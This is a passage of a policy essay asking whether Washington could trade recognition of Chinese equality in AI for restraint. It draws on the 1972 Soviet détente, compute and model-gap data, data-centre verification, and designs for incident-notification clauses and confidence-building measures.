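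The declaration that followed has only four points. In the last, the three leaders reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). The declaration sets no limits on weapons and does not mention AI, although Vladimir Putin had offered to cooperate on AI governance. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think-tank, summed up the meeting for Reuters: "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer". China's diplomacy with developing countries is supposed to disprove that view.

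### The refusal to negotiate as a nuclear peer

China's record on nuclear talks is the strongest evidence against the idea that it wants equal rank for its own sake. In 2020 the first Trump administration invited China to join arms negotiations with Russia, which would have given it a seat beside the two nuclear superpowers, but China declined. Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Foreign Ministry, said China would gladly take part if the United States first reduced its arsenal to China's level. When Trump revived the idea in August 2025, the ministry called it neither reasonable nor realistic.

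China argues that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts the totals at more than 600 warheads for China and more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, a ratio of about eight to one. A freeze at those numbers would make Chinese inferiority permanent. Equal ceilings would avoid that, but China would probably have to accept inspections, and a country with a small force depends on its rivals not knowing exactly where its weapons are.

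Moscow had faced a milder version of the problem. It entered the SALT talks with nearly as many launchers as the United States, so it was content for a freeze to put its position on record. China may be waiting until its arsenal is larger, when its leaders might find a three-way treaty more attractive. The Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The last treaty limiting American and Russian forces expired in February 2026, which removed one reason to hurry.

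China made a small concession in Shenzhen by promising a dialogue on nuclear risks, though without setting a date, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the leaders' decisions. This is consistent with Beijing's agreement elsewhere to human control over nuclear launches, an incident channel for AI and a declaration among major powers, all of which treat China as an equal without limiting its forces or models. It has refused the one form of equal treatment that would impose such limits.

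Chinese leaders therefore probably do want Washington to treat them as equals, but they want at least two other things just as much. They want access to American technology, and they want to lead the countries that distrust any arrangement between China and the United States. On AI, they have asked the United States for respect, talks and an end to chip restrictions. They have not asked it to name China as joint leader, and when Trump more or less did so, they changed the subject.

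## Whether the exchange could work with China over AI

For a status concession to bring restraint in AI, China would have to want American recognition enough to accept limits in return, and the two countries would have to be close enough to parity for the recognition to be believable. Washington would have to define the restraint it wanted and verify that China complied. The two governments would also have to interpret their agreement the same way, American politicians would have to tolerate it for years, and other states would have to accept it. The 1972 exchange did not meet all of these conditions either.

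| Condition | Moscow in 1972 | China and AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The rival values American recognition | Yes, though it signed the missile limits mainly for security | Probably, but it wants chips and followers at least as much |
| Parity exists and both sides can see it | In launchers, but not in warheads | Close on some tests of models, distant in computing power |
| Washington can define and check the restraint | For missiles, but not for conduct in the Third World | Partly for data centres, hardly at all for what runs in them |
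| Both sides read the words alike | No | Unlikely without precise definitions |
| Washington can sustain the concession at home | Until about 1976 | Doubtful |
| Third states accept it | Grudgingly | They could do more to obstruct it |

### Respect in return for restraint

American arguments about AI talks with China mostly concern chips, verification and accidents, and few address status directly. One exception is ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue*, written a week after American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024. It suggests that the West could offer "face stuff", such as high-level scientific exchanges and previews of American commercial models, if China largely went along with measures such as export controls.

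The historical support for this comes from Joslyn Barnhart's account of the 1960 Paris summit. Barnhart thinks Khrushchev was close to seeking détente, and would have persisted even after the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane if Eisenhower had not flaunted American spying. The case shows how humiliation can ruin a negotiation. It is weaker evidence that courtesy can persuade a government to show restraint, and export controls are a lot to ask a government to tolerate.

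China's conduct at the Geneva talks suggests that it would refuse to accept U.S. export controls in exchange for scientific visits. Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent foreign-policy specialists (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). *MAD problem* reports that, according to people familiar with the talks, the Chinese would not discuss AI safety until Washington lifted the controls. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Chinese companies and officials have repeatedly called the controls the biggest constraint on their AI development.

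A limit on AI could also lower China's status in the eyes of its own leaders. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish research institute FIIA, notes that leaders of great powers often expect any power that lags in AI to lose status. If Xi thinks so, a declaration of equality would have to raise China's status by more than the limit lowered it.

### How large is the gap?

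The missile launcher was a useful unit in 1972 because each government could see the other's launchers and roughly agree on what counted as one. AI has no such unit. Some comparisons use models' test scores and others use the time one country takes to match the other's models, and the two methods give very different impressions of the gap between them.

The United States and China look almost level on test scores. Stanford University's AI Index found that the leading American model was 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026 and that the gap "has effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent in October.

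The American lead is clearer when measured in time. The research group Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. The US government's AI testing centre put one leading Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, eight months behind and reported that the gap was widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that independent measurements showed a roughly constant gap. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the upper end of the gap at nine months. These figures are consistent with Stanford's, since the last few points on a test can take months to gain.

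The size of the lead also depends on the skill being measured. In an American and British study of cyberattack ability, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Cyberattack ability was the skill that worried both governments in 2026.

China and the United States are far from parity in computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, Epoch AI, November 2026) compares Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger has about as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 7 percent of Colossus 2's total. Of the other Chinese sites examined, only two were likely to match or slightly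 exceed Horinger.

National figures also show a large American lead, which matters because a single site might be unrepresentative. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiplied the number of chips each company makes by the power of each chip and found that Nvidia would produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of more than 500 machines, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's total performance and China 15 percent. American private investment in AI was 23 times China's, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

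In 1972 the Soviet Union led in missile launchers and the United States led in warheads, so Washington could accept the Soviet lead and keep its own. China has no similar lead to offset the American one in AI models and chips. It leads in AI patents, industrial robots and energy infrastructure, but nobody proposes to limit those.

The United States also partly controls the gap in models. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 1 December 2026, separates what Chinese laboratories achieve with their own chips, staff and data from what they derive from the United States. The latter includes smuggled chips and distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The Soviet missile force would have kept growing whatever American factories did, whereas Chinese models might improve more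 slowly if American ones did. It is hard to recognize a level that would change when the United States changed its own policy.

### Recognition ahead of parity

Nixon acknowledged a force that Brezhnev had already built, so a Soviet sceptic could say that Nixon had merely admitted a fact. If Washington recognized China as an equal in AI now, it would do so before China had caught up. Beijing might value the recognition more for that reason, and the offer would lose value if Chinese laboratories closed the gap.

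But early recognition would be less believable while Washington was tightening chip controls to keep its lead. In the inequality used earlier, it might raise *v*, the value China places on recognition, from 5 to 7, but lower *p*, the chance that Washington honours it, from 0.8 to 0.3. With these illustrative numbers, the product would fall from 4 to 2.1, so the more flattering offer would be worth less to China.

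The absence of parity is a bigger problem for the limits themselves. Suppose both countries agreed that no data centre could exceed the computing power of 500,000 H100s. Horinger could grow sixfold, while Colossus 2, at about 1.1 million, would have to shut down more than half its capacity. A freeze at present levels would instead hold China at a small fraction of American computing power, much like the nuclear freeze that Beijing has already refused. The Vladivostok ceiling, by contrast, required only small changes on each side.

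McGuire would deal with this by widening the gap first. He thinks closing loopholes in export controls could extend the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. Chinese leaders would then fear American models enough to want limits on them, and would keep an agreement because they expected the Americans to detect and punish violations. SALT offers some support for this argument, since Moscow most wanted to limit missile defences, where American technology was ahead.

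However, the Soviet Union had nearly as many launchers as the United States when it agreed to talk. Tong Zhao, an expert on nuclear arms control at Carnegie, says in *MAD problem* that Chinese strategists generally distrust agreements with a technologically superior power. McGuire himself cites Chinese military writers who regard arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages and who think Soviet concessions hastened the country's decline. A wider gap would give them more reason to distrust arms control. McGuire explains convincingly why China will not accept serious limits today, but if China were two years behind, it might put more money into chips, as it has into warheads.

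### Checking a limit

Both SALT agreements relied on each country's own satellites to verify compliance and barred each country from interfering with the other's. A silo took months to dig, was visible from orbit and had one purpose.

Satellites can find data centres too. For the Horinger study, Cottier and Bye bought high-resolution images and used the type, size and number of cooling units to estimate how much heat each building could shed, and from that how much power its servers could draw. They excluded one zone because it had too few cooling towers for AI chips. Moving fans and what looked like water vapour helped show which buildings were running. The images could not show the chips, so the researchers inferred the models and numbers from Huawei's sales and assumed a four-month lag before installation. Their estimate of 81,000 chips has a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000, which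 is much more uncertain than American counts of Soviet silos were in 1972.

Even an exact count of chips would not show how they are used. Horinger's chips, running for 90 days, would supply the equivalent of about 7.3 million H100-days. Their owner could use that computing power to train one very large model, train several small ones or answer customers' questions, and the building would look much the same from above. Verifying a limit on training therefore requires evidence from inside the building.

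*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that Washington and Beijing head a group of states that would cap the size of training runs and forbid dangerous kinds of research. Members would track AI chips and check how they were used. This monitoring would be far more intrusive than anything in SALT. Soviet leaders refused on-site inspections for MIRVs, and Chinese laboratories would have commercial as well as military reasons to refuse. According to *MAD problem*, some people in China already suspect that requests to share safety data are a ruse to obtain technical secrets.

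Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the whole approach. They argue that arms control counts and caps weapons, but the same AI model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email with no change that an inspector could see. They also expect China to cheat, because the Communist Party would decide whether Chinese companies obeyed an agreement, while American courts would enforce it against American companies.

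Their objection about enforcement is strong, but their alternative, denying China chips and everything needed to make them, has a similar weakness. They describe Chinese organizations seeking restricted chips through cloud services, and an alleged scheme in Singapore to disguise where servers were going. If Washington cannot track chips well enough to verify a treaty, it will also struggle to enforce its export controls. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out that enforcing the present controls would require something like the customer checks that banks perform. Better records of who owns and rents chips would help with either policy.

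Private companies complicate the task further. Armies owned the missiles in 1972, but companies own most of the largest AI machines. According to Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, the United States has three leading laboratories and China has a changing group of dozens, so an agreement binding China would have to cover firms founded after Xi signed it. Washington has also had trouble controlling its own firms. According to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, most American companies found ways around the tariffs and export controls that successive administrations used to draw them out of China.

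A numerical ceiling would also go out of date quickly. The computing power of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate it would grow almost 400-fold over five years, the term of the Interim Agreement.

Released models are easier to check than training. Once a company releases a model, foreign testers can examine it, as American and British testers did with Kimi K3. Other countries could therefore partly verify, without inspectors, whether a company had met a duty to test for particular dangers before release. Such a duty would not cover models that a laboratory or an army kept for its own use.

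### Support at home and abroad

Equal ceilings on arms met Senator Jackson's demand in the 1970s, at least on paper. A senator who took up his cause today would object to equal ceilings on AI, because they would hold back the United States, which is ahead. Identical duties to test models or report accidents would be easier to defend, since they would not reduce the American lead.

Formal commitments of any kind already have opponents. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the Washington think-tank R Street, favours continuing talks but advises the government to sign nothing. R Street worries that the Treasury, which has led the talks, will negotiate binding commitments because they look like achievements at a summit. The Carnegie Endowment supports dialogue but would reject any deal that exchanged chips for Chinese safety promises. An administration that offered China equal standing would have to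 persuade supporters of dialogue as well as its opponents.

Critics also fear giving authority to rules that China writes. Dodge and Hochberg see Beijing's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization as an attempt to build a body in which China sets the terms. They compare it with Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology, some of which ended up in weapons programmes. By their reasoning, American recognition would make such a body harder for other countries to ignore. That is a serious drawback if Washington endorses an organization China has designed, but a much smaller one if the two countries co-chair a forum whose rules both must approve.

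*US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further towards equality. It proposes a treaty to govern AI "on equal terms" in place of hardware controls that one country imposes on the other. The treaty would limit development only when a serious threat, such as humans losing control of AI, came too close. Each country might refuse to regulate alone for fear of giving the other an advantage, and the treaty would remove that fear. This argument about incentives is sound, but the difficulty would then be getting both governments to agree that the danger had arrived, when one of them was probably ahead. Replacing the chip controls would also be a large material concession, so China's consent would reveal little about the value of recognition.

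Third countries have more power over the outcome than they had in 1972, when France could not alter the balance of American and Soviet launchers even if it resented the Basic Principles. Today, Chinese companies obtain American chips through third countries and rent them over the internet, so enforcing a limit would depend on foreign customs officers and cloud companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) put worldwide spending on data centres this year at almost $1 trillion, about $670 billion of it from the largest American technology companies. The rest is enough to build some very large sites outside both countries.

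US allies in Europe and Asia would probably see a joint US-Chinese chairmanship as the kind of joint superpower rule they feared in the 1970s, and poorer countries might ask why China had joined the rich countries' club. The two governments could answer both complaints by letting any state join on the same terms. China would then not get the exclusive rank that Brezhnev prized, but open membership would fit its public calls for sovereign equality.

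### What Washington could offer

A concession could take several forms, which differ in how much rank they confer and what Washington could reasonably ask for in return.

| Form | What it would acknowledge | What Washington could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Joint chairmanship of a forum on AI risks | China as one of two leaders | Chinese laboratories join shared tests for dangerous abilities |
| Identical duties | The same rights and obligations, whatever the gap | Both countries test models for help with biological weapons before release |
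| Shared incident rules | China's right to notice and an answer | Named contacts, a deadline and a joint review |
| Declaration of principles | Equality in general terms | A list of specific acts that both will avoid |

A declaration is the riskiest of these because Washington would grant all the recognition on the day of the signing, as Nixon did. Language for one is easy to find. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* gives the two countries, as leaders in AI, a "special responsibility" to prevent military AI from harming civilians. The same phrase appears in the third of the Basic Principles and in Xi's remarks at Shenzhen, where it implied high rank but required nothing specific.

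A joint chairmanship would spread the recognition over time, because the two countries would have to renew it at every meeting. Washington could withhold the next renewal if China stopped cooperating. But publicly withdrawing a seat is the kind of humiliation that Barnhart blames for the failure in Paris, and a president might hesitate to do it over a minor breach.

An AI agreement that imposed the same duties on the United States and China would resemble the ABM Treaty, which gave Moscow equal rights without calling it a superpower. It would also be more believable than praise as recognition of China's status, because Washington would have to accept those duties too, including some that American companies disliked.

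### A sample clause

A clause on AI could tie equality to restraint, which the Basic Principles did not do:

> The two governments make all decisions under this agreement as equals. Each will notify the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI model developed in its territory has entered, without permission, a computer system that controls power, water or hospitals in the other's territory. If one government withholds such a notice, the other may suspend their joint meetings until it receives the notice.

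The duty is narrow and has a deadline, and the penalty applies to the part of the agreement that confers status. The two governments could still interpret the duty quite differently.

| Words | A likely American reading | A likely Chinese reading |
|---|---|---|
| "as equals" | An equal vote under this agreement only | An acknowledgement of equality in AI generally, with which chip controls are inconsistent |
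| "of learning" | As soon as a company or agency knows | When the central government has confirmed the facts |
| "developed in its territory" | Includes a published Chinese model that someone else has altered | Only models that the developer still controls |
| "withholds" | Stays silent when Washington has evidence | Stays silent after both governments agree that an incident took place |

The wording of the notice clause matters a great deal, as a real case shows. In November 2025 the American company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to carry out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign. Dodge and Hochberg report about thirty targets and roughly four successful intrusions. The sample clause would not have required Beijing to give notice, because the model was American. It would have required Washington to give notice only if the targets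 had included a power, water or hospital system in China. The drafters could instead attach the duty to whoever operates the model, but then each government would have to report its own spies, which neither would do.

More general wording would make matters worse. Lonergan notes that Beijing sees AI as a risk to the regime and the party as well as to international security. If the clause required each side to prevent "misuse", Chinese officials could apply it to an American chatbot that helped people criticize the Party. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the American research institute IAPS, sensibly lists shared definitions of risks and incidents first among the dialogue's tasks. Experts have already begun some of this work. In Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a participant describes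 unofficial meetings that have continued quietly for several years and covered terminology as well as loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks.

### The case for confidence-building measures

Lonergan would ask for much less. Both countries expect large military benefits from AI, in everything from intelligence analysis to the choice of targets, so neither will readily limit it. But both fear that it could cause an accidental conflict between two nuclear powers. In a 2021 paper on military AI, China warned of "strategic miscalculation". Confidence-building measures could lower that danger, and they don't require parity, inspectors or Senate approval.

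Encouraging examples from the Cold War include the Moscow-Washington hotline of 1963 and the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, which outlasted détente. RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026) draws on SALT to propose something somewhat more ambitious, a cabinet-level meeting before the end of 2026 on limits for military AI. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) looks for measures that would prevent accidents without unrealistic constraints on military innovation. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a lightweight but formal system for notifying the other side and sharing information. The IAPS design adds consultation and review after an incident.

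One weakness of such measures is that either side can suspend them. *MAD problem* notes that China ended talks on climate change in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. An incident channel is most useful during a crisis, when Beijing would be most tempted to close it in protest. McGuire adds that Washington and Moscow agreed on nothing substantial until the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them, and that Chinese leaders have been through nothing similar. He is writing about serious limits, but his point is also a reason to doubt how carefully officials would maintain a channel they had never needed.

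Recognition would add little to measures this modest. China agreed to the AI dialogue and the incident channel in September 2026 even though the American text left out the word "respect", so it evidently considered them worth having, or at least harmless, without it. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that the dialogue should not involve trading concessions at all. It proposes that technical experts meet often, share research on assessing models, and take up red lines only after restoring some trust.

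An offer of equal standing is more likely to matter for steps that would burden China without threatening its progress in AI. Examples include shared testing of models before release and joint review after an incident, which would require Chinese officials to answer foreign questions about a Chinese company. Beijing would probably refuse to let American experts examine its laboratories' work, but it might accept a joint panel, with a Chinese co-chair, that asked both countries' companies the same questions. American laboratories would then have to answer Chinese questions too, and the White House would have to require it.
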